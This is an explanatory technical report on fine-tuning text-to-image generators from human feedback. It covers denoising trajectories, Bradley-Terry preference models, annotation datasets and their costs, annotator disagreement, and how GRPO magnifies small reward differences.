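# Training generative image models from human feedback on finished images

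## How image generators work and where human judgement enters

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps until an image remains. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further on people's judgements of the pictures it makes. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the method had already worked well for language models. One difficulty with images is that the model changes the picture dozens of times but people see only the final result, so a single judgement has to guide the training for all of those changes.

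### From noise to picture

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes the three parts of a typical system: a text encoder that turns the prompt into lists of numbers, a generator that removes the noise, and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and a more compact code called the latent. The generator works only on latents. This arrangement goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), in which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for diffusion on raw pixels, where training often took hundreds of GPU-days. They first trained the autoencoder to drop detail too fine for the eye to notice, then ran the diffusion process on latents. A single pass through the decoder turns the finished latent into an image.

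In Qwen-Image-2.0, a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, the autoencoder shrinks each side of a picture sixteenfold and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining position, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). This reduces a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels from about 3.1 million colour values to a latent of 262,144 numbers, a twelfth as many.

To train the generator, developers take the latent of a captioned image, mix in a random amount of noise, and adjust the network until it can predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. Making a new picture runs this backwards. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write the pure noise at the start as $x_T$ and the finished latent as $x_0$. At each denoising step the network takes the current latent $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the prompt $c$, and outputs a slightly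 cleaner average, $\mu_\theta$. The sampler then draws the next latent from a bell curve around that average:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\sigma_t$ for the amount of fresh noise added at step $t$. Many samplers add none, and with those the starting noise and the prompt alone determine the picture. The sequence from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is called the trajectory. The prompt influences every step. In Rombach and colleagues' design, it does so through cross-attention, which lets each part of the latent draw on the words most relevant to it.

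A trajectory usually has 20 to 50 latents, according to *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023). Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps, and FLUX Dev, another widely used generator, takes 50 by default, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes. Developers can also train a fast copy of a slow model, and Qwen's copy needs only four steps. Early steps settle composition and layout, and late ones fill in texture and fine detail. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) starts from this division.

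Most recent generators are flow-matching models. They learn a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move along a straight line between image and noise, $x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $s$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a straight line is appealing because a curved path takes many steps to follow, while a perfectly straight one would take a single step. The models in use still take dozens. Generators that produce a picture token by token, as a language model produces a sentence, face the same problem of receiving only one score, after the picture is finished. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) includes them among the systems to which researchers have extended the same training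 methods.

### What pretraining leaves out

For a flow-matching model, the quantity that pretraining reduces is the average of

$$\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \rVert^2$$

the squared gap between the predicted velocity and the true one. Everything in it comes from the dataset or from a random number generator. No term records whether anybody likes the picture, and an error in a patch of sky costs as much as an equal error in a finger. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, list what the objective fails to capture directly: harmony of composition, texture, faithfulness to the prompt, consistency of style.

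Black and colleagues point to evidence that imitating good pictures more closely does not necessarily produce the qualities users want. Pretraining approximately maximizes likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to its training images. When researchers altered this objective to follow likelihood more strictly, image quality often fell. Captions also omit much that a user may care about. Black and colleagues give the example of file size, which a prompt cannot control because captions rarely mention it.

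Developers can instead build some human taste into the training data. The Qwen team filtered its high-resolution images for visual appeal, and after 950,000 steps of pretraining gave the model about 10,000 more on images that staff had partly selected by hand. This teaches the model which pictures to imitate but gives it no information about its own mistakes, which can be obvious ones. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues had people check about 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open model, against simple prompts. The labellers marked 70 percent of the images as good when the prompt specified a colour, but only 34 percent when it specified a number of objects. The team had balanced good and bad labels across the dataset, so these are not raw success rates, but the gap between colour and counting is still clear.

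### Why people judge the finished image

If the early steps settle the layout, a person could in principle judge early whether the picture is going well, but the noisy latent itself is of little use for this. Yang and colleagues remark that scoring images close to pure noise is extremely hard even for an experienced expert.

At any step, the model's output implies a predicted clean image, an estimate of where the trajectory will end, which is better to look at than the noisy latent. For a flow-matching model the estimate is $\hat{x}_0 = x_s - s\,v_\theta$. Take one number in the latent whose clean value is 2 and whose noise value is −1. At $s = 0.8$ the mixture is −0.4 and the true velocity is −1 − 2 = −3, so the estimate with that velocity is −0.4 + 0.8 × 3 = 2, which equals the clean value.

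The network can only estimate the true velocity, because many different pictures could lie behind the same noisy latent. Training on squared error pushes the estimate towards an average over those pictures. *DiffusionBrowser* (Hong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) showed this effect in a tiny video model trained on clips of a single white dot that moved left, moved right or stood still. The model's early estimates sometimes contained several bright dots at once. In a realistic scene, the same averaging turns a hand that might go up or down into a smear.

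How much an automatic judge can tell from a blurred preview depends on the question it is given. *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of images from the same prompt, one of which would end up correct and the other wrong, and tested whether automatic judges could pick the right one from previews at step 8 of 40. ImageReward, a popular reward model (a network trained on human judgements to predict the score people would give), was right 52 percent of the time on counting prompts, where guessing gives 50, compared with 72 percent on the finished images. But a general vision model that answered narrow questions, such as whether there are exactly four bananas, got 86 percent right from the same previews, so the information about layout is already there at that step.

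No people took part in that test, and an object detector supplied the correct answers. Counting bananas in a blurred image is also much easier than predicting which of two blurred images will become the one a person prefers. Texture, faces and hands are not yet visible at that stage. Hong and colleagues, who build preview tools for users, accept that the best preview for a human viewer is the final output. Judging every step of a 40-step trajectory would also take forty times as much work as judging only the finished image.

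### Forms of judgement

The simplest judgement is a mark of good or bad. Lee and colleagues showed labellers three images from the same prompt at a time and asked whether each one matched the prompt. Labellers could skip hard cases, and did so 5 percent of the time. This method works when the criterion is clear. For artistic or open-ended prompts, the team expected rankings of several images from best to worst to be more informative. In *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an evaluator sorts a batch into good and bad images and then picks the single best one, which adds some ranking to the simple marks.

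A numerical rating records how good one image is, while a pairwise comparison records only which of two images from the same prompt the annotator thinks is better. Xu and colleagues collected both. For the ratings, annotators gave each image one to five points for quality (clarity, lighting, colour, texture) and for fidelity (correct structure, no visible artefacts). In their experiment, training with a reward model built on ratings produced better-looking pictures than training with one built on comparisons. They support this with sample images but no count of human votes, and the two sets of annotations used different instructions, so it is weak evidence about ratings and comparisons in general.

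Ratings go into training as they are. Comparisons need a model that turns choices into scores, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each image has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of a person preferring image A to image B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Then $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the chance that a person prefers A is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73 percent. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The formula can also be used to find the difference from people's choices. If 73 people out of 100 prefer A, the difference is ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1. To fit scores to a set of choices, a training program minimizes the negative logarithm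 of the probability of each choice. In the example, this value is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, so unexpected votes affect the scores more.

The model assumes that a single score per image determines how often one image beats another. If an image C has a score of −0.5, it loses to B 73 percent of the time, and the formula then requires A to beat C 88 percent of the time, even if people choose differently. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

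Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve on a different scale. In a public arena where users vote between images without knowing which model made them, Xu and colleagues' model rose from 1115 to 1193 points after training against reward models. On the standard Elo scale, this 78-point gap means the new version would win about 61 percent of direct comparisons with the old one.

### Sparse, terminal and delayed rewards

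A judgement becomes a reward when a program uses it for training. The reward for a finished image is terminal, sparse and delayed. It is terminal because it comes once, at the end of the trajectory. It is sparse because most steps receive nothing. Black and colleagues, for example, treat denoising as a series of decisions and set the reward to zero at every step except the last. It is delayed because it arrives long after the choices that led to it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists sparsity and delay as separate problems. Rewards can be sparse without being delayed, as in a game that rarely awards points but awards them immediately after a good move.

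An image generator might take 40 steps to produce a portrait with beautiful light and a six-fingered hand. A person who rates the finished portrait gives it one low score, which doesn't show which steps produced the light and which produced the fingers.

That delay lies within a single trajectory and exists however quickly the score arrives. Another delay comes from waiting for the score. A person may take minutes to answer a reward query, or leave it until the next day, and the program may update the model in the meantime. The answer then concerns an image from an earlier version. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this matters because the theory behind policy gradients, the training rules that much of this field relies on, assumes that every output comes from the current model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measured the effect on language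 models that were learning mathematical reasoning. Older outputs slowed early learning, most of all when the program accepted outputs up to eight updates old. Image generators may not react in the same way.

A program can avoid stale answers by waiting. Xu and colleagues send each batch of images to their reward models in the background, but compute the update only once all the scores have come back. Waiting for people would delay training more, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as one reason to let them answer at their own pace. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a system that does this for simulated robots. Annotators compare recorded movements while training continues, and after every 50 new labels the program retrains a reward model and rescores its stored recordings. A simulated walker learned to do front flips with 200 human answers. Late answers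 do less harm in this system because a comparison of two old recordings still gives information about what the person wants.

### The training loop

Most of these methods repeatedly generate images, obtain judgements of them and update the model. In Hiranaka and colleagues' version, a person marks each batch of Stable Diffusion's images during training. The program turns the marks into rewards and uses them to update the model, which then generates the next batch. About 500 marks were enough for several of their tasks.

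Lee and colleagues went through each step once. They generated their images, collected all the labels, trained a reward model on them and then updated the generator. This is offline feedback, a fixed dataset of judgements collected before the generator's training begins. Online feedback is collected during training, on images from the current model. A fixed dataset is convenient because many people can contribute to it at any hour and other teams can reuse it, but it describes the images of an earlier model. As training changes the generator, its images look less and less like the ones people judged, and new kinds of mistake go unmarked. Online feedback follows the model as it changes, but it requires people to be available throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) observes that, for language models, learning from human preference is by nature an online problem,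 which developers turn into an offline one to avoid that requirement.

Many image systems combine online images with offline human judgements. Xu and colleagues' annotators judged a fixed set of images in advance, and the reward models then scored new images from the current generator during training. In papers on image generators, "online" training usually means this arrangement, in which no person judges images during training.

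## What it takes to collect human judgements at scale

A fixed dataset of judgements needs many images, many people and some way to tell careful answers from careless ones. Two datasets from 2023 show the main ways to organize this work. The ImageReward team hired and trained annotators, while the Pick-a-Pic team gave the public an image generator and recorded which pictures people chose.

### Hired annotators: ImageReward

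*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its prompts from DiffusionDB, an open collection of 1.8 million prompts from real users. Many of those prompts are alike, so the team used a measure of similarity to select a varied set of 10,000. DiffusionDB also supplied four to nine images for each prompt, which made 177,304 possible pairs to compare.

A professional annotation company helped to recruit the workers. Candidates studied a manual with examples and then took a test, and the team rejected those whose answers agreed too little with the researchers' and with other annotators'. For each prompt, an annotator did three things:

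1. chose a category for the prompt and ticked a box if it was unclear or offensive;
2. rated every image from one to seven for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and flagged faults such as malformed bodies;
3. dragged the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

The manual illustrates its criteria with examples: Spider-Man should have two legs, and a unicorn should have one horn. Under its rules for conflicting criteria, annotators should usually rank a well-formed, harmless picture above one that follows the prompt more closely. Quality inspectors checked every annotation and passed invalid ones to another annotator.

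Ranking nine images in the five slots yields up to 32 comparisons from one task, because nine images make 36 pairs and at least four of those must be ties. The comparisons are not independent, since misplacing one image can make as many as eight of them wrong. In two months the team collected valid annotations for 8,878 prompts and 136,892 compared pairs, about 15 per prompt. It had already spent months designing the procedure. The team gives no detail about pay except that it offered market wages.

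### Volunteers: Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app for *Pick-a-Pic* in which a user types a prompt, sees two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. After a choice, the app replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. The team also tried four images, and two images without ties, but two images with ties kept users most engaged and gave the most consistent answers.

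The team found users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and did not pay them. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team banned users for making sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, running several copies of the app at once or answering implausibly fast. It also capped each user at 1,000 interactions and raised that limit from time to time.

This brought in 968,965 judgements on 66,798 prompts from 6,394 users, an average of about 150 per user. The experiments in the paper used an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training examples. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) reports 58,000 prompts, 1,025,015 images and 959,000 comparisons in the later public release, Pick-a-Pic v2.

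Pick-a-Pic's great advantage is that the person judging the picture also wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted. An ImageReward annotator has to guess what a stranger had in mind. When Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers to predict Pick-a-Pic users' choices, the predictions were only moderately better than chance. The Pick-a-Pic app was also much easier to scale, since each new judgement required little more than one new image.

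However, a click doesn't record why the user chose an image, and no inspector checks it. The team acknowledges that some users probably judged carelessly. People who try an image generator they found on Reddit may also have different tastes from other users. ImageReward's annotators followed common criteria and recorded specific faults, including body problems in about 21 percent of images. But the researchers set those criteria, so a model trained on the rankings also learns the researchers' priorities, whether or not users share them.

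### The price of a comparison

Pick-a-Pic's users were volunteers, so there is no record of what their labour would have cost. Karthik and colleagues estimated that the labels in version 2 would have cost $47,950, at an assumed rate of $0.05 for each of 959,000 comparisons. The estimate covers one answer per comparison and leaves out recruitment, training and inspection.

Other datasets require far more than one answer per image pair. One successor to *ImageReward*, *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), describes 918,315 image pairs, each judged by three annotators on four qualities. That makes about 11 million answers, which would cost roughly $551,000 at five cents each. For *HPSv3* (2025), annotators first had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair in the main dataset, so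 one pair would cost $0.45 to $0.95 at the same rate. The team trained only on pairs with very strong agreement, so it also had to collect answers it would not use.

Karthik and colleagues made their estimate to show how much cheaper automatic labels are. They took the same 58,000 prompts, generated one image per prompt with each of four models, and scored the images with five reward models. Labelling this synthetic dataset, called Syn-Pic, cost less than $20, because each reward model needed a few hours on one GPU. Generating the 232,000 images cost another $185.60. Using GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to compare the images would have cost over $450.

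The two datasets differ in size. Four images make six pairs, so Syn-Pic contains at most 348,000 comparisons, which people would charge $17,400 to label at the assumed rate. That is still hundreds of times more than $20. More importantly, the $20 leaves out the cost of the reward models. Four of the five were trained on human judgements, including PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so the $20 is the cost of reusing existing human labels.

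### Judging every image in a training run

People could instead judge images during training. Suppose they score 80 images per epoch (one round of generating images and updating the model) for 400 epochs. That makes 32,000 judgements, which would cost $1,600 at $0.05 each and take about 44 hours at five seconds each.

Many laboratories could afford $1,600, but the delay is harder to accept. One person needs almost seven minutes to judge each batch of 80, and the GPUs may sit idle during that time. Ten people could finish a batch in 40 seconds, but all ten would have to be available for each of the 400 batches. If every image needed nine opinions, as in the most careful datasets, the cost would rise to $14,400.

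Developers also usually train more than once. Each time they change a setting and retrain, the model makes new images that people have to judge. Thirty such runs would cost $48,000, about as much as the estimate for all of Pick-a-Pic v2. A reward model trained on a fixed dataset can score the images from every run within seconds, at any hour, for little more than the cost of computing. This is the main practical reason developers use reward models, even though these models introduce errors of their own. Methods that need only a few hundred or a few thousand live human judgements avoid much of the expense.

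Recent runs are larger than this example. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step, or 1,152 images per step and 172,800 over 150 steps. At five seconds per image, people would need 240 hours to judge them, which would cost $8,640, and the paper compares more than a dozen runs.

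### How much human data recent models use

Technical reports on image generators often explain how people judged the images without giving the total number of judgements. In *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators scored six images per prompt from one to five, and the developers discarded images that scored three so that every pair had a clear winner. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators picked the best and worst of several images, or reported that all were unsatisfactory. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) reports one million prompts in its preference data, but the number of judgements could be quite different.

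Xu and colleagues evaluated Qwen-Image-2.0 with an automatic judge trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 professional artists. They do not say how many ratings went into the reward models they used to train it. According to Karthik and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open model from 2024, trained it on 3 million human preferences.

Ban and colleagues work at Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images from different models. After removing careless voters and poor prompts, the team had about 5 million votes, gathered between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 models. The team trained a reward model on these votes and used it to improve two generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. It then entered the new versions in the live leaderboard, where FLUX.2's rating rose by 69 points. The training also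 used automatic checks of the images, so the gain can't be attributed to the votes alone.

To find out how many votes were necessary, the team repeated the FLUX.2 training using reward models trained on fewer votes. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained generator won against the original, and the cost of the votes at the assumed $0.05 each.

| Votes used | Win rate against the original | Cost at $0.05 per vote |
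|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% | $500 |
| 100,000 | 60.7% | $5,000 |
| 500,000 | 61.1% | $25,000 |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% | $280,000 |

The first 100,000 votes account for most of the improvement. The next 5.5 million added 3.5 percentage points, which may still be worthwhile for a company whose users vote anyway. A Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged these comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and the team trained each version only once, so the difference between 60.7 and 61.1 percent means little. The reward models trained on fewer votes were earlier snapshots from a single training run, so they had also received less training.

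### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a developer can ask it to grade a picture. Using its grades as training labels assumes that it ranks images much as people would. This assumption is safest for faults that anyone can check. *Z-Image* (2025) used such models to assemble candidate pairs in which, for example, only one image spelled the requested words correctly. People then verified the pairs, because assembling many good ones entirely by hand was too slow.

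*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model, rather than people, labels the images. The model scored five images per prompt on nine qualities, and the program paired the highest-scoring image with the lowest. One GPU ran this model while eight others trained the generator for a day. The system takes very little compute, but if the model's scores differ systematically from people's preferences, nothing in the labelling will reveal it.

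Karthik and colleagues tested automatic labels with Syn-Pic, whose labels came from five dedicated reward models. They trained SDXL, an open image generator, on different sets of labelled pairs and measured how well it followed long prompts by having a vision model answer questions about each picture. SDXL scored 74.65 before this training, 76.74 after training on Pick-a-Pic's human labels, and 78.84 after training on the reward models' labels instead. In a separate study with 450 prompts, people preferred pictures from the team's final version, which learned from full rankings, to those from the version trained on human labels.

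This does not prove that the automatic labels were more accurate, because Syn-Pic's images came from newer generators than Pick-a-Pic's, and better images can help however they are labelled. Random labels alone raised the score to 75.66, producing almost half the improvement that human labels did. A fair test would compare automatic and human labels on the same images.

Ban and colleagues tested using a vision-language model as the only source of reward. Another model had broken 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested object was present, and the vision-language model answered them for each new image. FLUX.2 got worse when trained on these answers alone, winning only 36.6 percent of comparisons with the original. It won 50.7 percent when trained with the reward model built from human votes alone, and 58.9 percent with both. In the team's sample images,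 training on the answers alone washed out detail and dropped style and scenery specified in the prompts, even though the questions also covered style. Gemini judged these comparisons too, so the benefit of combining the two rewards was measured by another model.

A vision-language model can also reduce the number of human labels needed. *RationalRewards* (2026) took 80,000 comparisons that people had made for earlier datasets and used a model to write reasons for each choice. About 72 percent of the explanations passed a consistency check. The paper reports using 10 to 20 times less data than usual, and attributes the reduction to what the model had already learned about images.

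### Real images in place of labelled pairs

In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose replacing labelled pairs of generated images with real photographs. They point out that even the winner of a pair may have strange colours or a distorted hand, and the label doesn't show what a good picture would look like. Their method assumes that a well-chosen photograph is better than a damaged copy of it, so nobody has to compare the two.

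The team took professional photographs and used a program to find the most prominent region of each. An older image generator then redrew that region, usually less well. Each original was paired with its altered copy, with the original as the preferred image and the copy as the rejected one. The first stage of training moved the output of the generator being trained closer to the photographs in general, and the second stage used the pairs.

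Training on 512 pairs raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 20.65 to 21.04. The same model trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 reached 21.03. On a second reward model, HPSv3, the model trained with the photographs scored higher, at 7.33 against 6.80. In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people preferred a newer generator trained this way to the alternatives. The study is encouraging but small, and most of the evidence is reward-model scores.

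Human judgement also enters this method less visibly. Photographers and curators had already selected the photographs for their appearance, and the team chose the 512 pairs whose originals had the highest PickScore. This could favour the method when it is evaluated with PickScore. The photographs also came from the dataset behind HPSv3, which may help the method's HPSv3 score. When the team replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, an image-sharing site, PickScore rose further, to 21.57. The method may therefore depend on people having liked the images, whether or not they are photographs.

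Photographs are also a poor guide to some of what people request. Kirstain and colleagues argue that people mainly use image generators to make fiction, which cameras cannot record. Chen and colleagues say their method does not replace human judgement, and they found it worked well as an extra stage after training on human preferences.

Other teams have used the same idea to train reward models. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) built comparisons from real images and its generator's own output, without the usual annotation, and reported very good results. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) trains a reward model to tell a set of preferred images from generated ones. Adding more examples helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off.

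*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports a case where the approach failed. The researchers used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. They paired 288 ordinary photographs with images the model generated from the same captions, but training on these pairs had no detectable effect on its image generation. The result was the same when both images in each pair came from a model, so the photographs were probably not the cause.

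## Disagreement and error in human judgements

Two people who compare the same pair of images often choose differently. One of them may have misread the prompt or clicked the wrong picture. Both may have looked carefully but have different tastes, or the images may be so alike that either choice is reasonable. Whatever the reason, a dataset records each choice as a vote for one image. More votes cancel out mistakes, but they can't settle a difference of taste, because no single answer is right for everyone.

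Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, give one example of error and one of disagreement from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. One user asked for the Titanic sinking into a glass of water and, probably by mistake, chose the image that the researchers considered clearly worse. Another asked for a fantasy illustration of a girl who used to be a cat. When the researchers showed the two images from that request to 25 people, 18 preferred the one the user had rejected, and seven agreed with the user.

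### Factual questions and matters of taste

People mostly agree when a question about an image has a factual answer. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 annotators checked statements about 600 images, with three people per image. All three gave the same answer for 84.9 percent of the statements. They agreed less often on negated statements, of which 70.2 percent were unanimous, compared with 88.3 percent of the rest. When people disagree on a factual question, either someone has made a mistake or the image is unclear.

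Even attentive people often disagree about which images they prefer. Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, asked three annotators to compare two sets of eight images on a five-point scale. They included 100 checks in which one set belonged to a different prompt, and the annotators' consensus was correct every time. Yet all three annotators gave the same answer in only 28.5 percent of comparisons on prompts from real users, against about 60 percent on plain captions of photographs. The researchers suspect that real prompts depend more on mood and style. The checks could catch only gross inattention, so some of the disagreement may come from carelessness.

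People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator gave the lowest or highest score to 10 percent of images, while another did so for 81 percent. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. Two people who rank images identically can still give them different scores. Comparing images avoids this problem, and the annotators' rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs than when they rated single images.

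### Agreement in HPD v2

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) measured agreement in detail for HPD v2, a dataset of 798,090 choices, in *Human Preference Score v2*. They hired 50 annotators and seven quality checkers. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61 percent passed. The test had no fixed pass mark, so a candidate who disagreed with the checkers could still be hired after explaining their choices well. This left more room for differences of taste than ImageReward's test, which excluded people who agreed too little with others.

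The training set of HPD v2 has 107,515 groups of four images. Only one annotator ranked each group, so the rankings can't be used to measure disagreement. In the test set, ten annotators ranked each of 400 groups. Each group had one image from each of nine models, and 100 of the groups also had a real photograph. The test rankings produced 153,000 comparisons. On average, two annotators agreed on 78.1 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

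Agreement varies widely around the average. The table shows agreement alongside the difference between the two models' average scores on HPS v2, the reward model the team trained on this dataset. The scores come from a separate set of prompts.

| Models compared | Difference in HPS v2 score | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 3.6 | 93.1% |
| LAFITE and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 2.4 | 90.6% |
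| VQ-Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 2.1 | 86.9% |
| CogView2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.5 | 62.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 0.2 | 65.2% |

Agreement tends to fall as the models get closer in quality. The lowest figure, 61.6 percent, is for FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, whose scores differ by 1.1. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this general pattern even if no rater is careless. If 95 percent of people prefer one image, two people chosen at random agree about 91 percent of the time, but if 73 percent prefer it, they agree only 61 percent of the time.

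This matters for training because a training program usually compares images from a single generator, which tend to be close in quality. Wu and colleagues also measured agreement on ImageReward's test images, which all came from Stable Diffusion, and found it was only 65.3 percent.

### What random errors cost

Suppose people would prefer a new version of a generator in a share $p$ of comparisons if nobody made mistakes, and each recorded vote is wrong with probability $e$. The share of recorded votes for the new version is then

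$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An error rate of $e$ multiplies the new version's lead over an even split by $1-2e$. If its true share is 55 percent, the lead is 5 percentage points. An error rate of 0.1 reduces that lead to 4 points, and a rate of 0.3 reduces it to 2. The new version stays ahead on average as long as $e$ is below one half.

A smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. The typical sampling error in a share based on $n$ votes is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For the lead to be twice the sampling error, a developer needs 400 votes if none are mistaken, 625 at an error rate of 0.1 and 2,500 at 0.3. An error rate of $e$ multiplies the number of votes needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.56 for $e = 0.1$ and 6.25 for $e = 0.3$.

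Measured agreement gives a rough estimate of $e$. If each person departs independently from a shared right answer with probability $e$, two people agree with probability $A = 1 - 2e(1-e)$, so $(1-2e)^2 = 2A - 1$. The overall agreement of 78.1 percent in HPD v2 implies an error rate of about 0.13, which means collecting 1.8 times as many votes as would be needed without errors. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, the rate is about 0.22, which requires 3.3 times as many. This calculation counts every difference of taste as an error, so it overstates how often people make mistakes.

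Relying on more votes to correct errors also assumes that the errors are random. If hurried annotators tend to choose the brighter image, collecting more of their votes won't correct that bias. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that most training methods for unreliable labels assume random or worst-case errors, while labels from vision-language models differ systematically from human judgements.

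### Three votes on one pair or one vote on three

A majority of three people is wrong only if at least two of them are. If each is wrong 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, the probability of this is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

The majority label is more reliable than a single vote, but it requires three votes. In the example with the 5-point lead, a developer would need about 1,240 pairs with three votes each, or about 3,720 votes in total. With one vote per pair, the developer would need more pairs but fewer votes, 2,500 of each.

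The better choice therefore depends on how much a new pair costs relative to a vote. At an error rate of 0.3, three votes per pair become worthwhile when a new pair costs about as much as one vote. At 0.1, a new pair has to cost about as much as four votes. The generated images for Syn-Pic cost less than a tenth of a cent each, against an assumed five cents per human vote. When training on generated images, it is therefore usually better to collect single votes on more pairs.

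Repeated votes make sense when each label has to be right, as in a test set, or when the developer wants to know how divided people are. HPD v2 uses one annotator for each training group and ten for each test group. If a dataset keeps only the majority label, a two-to-one vote looks the same as a three-to-none vote.

### Small differences and large advantages

Errors do more damage when a training method magnifies small differences. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method, generates a group of images from one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the generator more likely to produce similar images, and a negative one makes it less likely.

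Suppose a reward model scores four images 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the best image gets an advantage of 0.3 / 0.224, or 1.34. If the scores are instead 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the standard deviation is 0.0112 and the best image's advantage is 0.015 / 0.0112, which is also 1.34. The generator therefore learns as strongly from differences of 0.01 as from differences of 0.2. If the reward model's scores are typically off by 0.01, much of the second ranking is noise.

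Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained the open generator FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2 as the reward model. The HPS v2 scores kept rising, but at around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. When they used UnifiedReward instead, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. For each prompt, the program generates eight images and a vision-language model compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons. An image that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7. The program then computes advantages from these win rates as usual. On UniGenBench, the team's own test of how well images follow 600 prompts, FLUX.1-dev scored 61.30 before training. It reached 63.62 when trained on UnifiedReward's scores and 69.46 with Pref-GRPO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than people, judged these images.

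The researchers attribute much of the benefit to the wider spread of win rates. But Pref-GRPO, like GRPO, divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages in each group are equally spread out under both methods. The best of eight nearly identical images can still get a large advantage. Win rates do limit outliers. In a group of eight, no advantage exceeds 1.53 if the comparisons form a consistent ranking, whereas under GRPO a single image with an unusual score can reach 2.65.

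To help separate the causes, the team ran a control experiment that converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. This reduced the darkening in the sample images but raised the UniGenBench score only from 63.62 to 64.32. Most of the remaining gain came from using a model that evaluates both images together.

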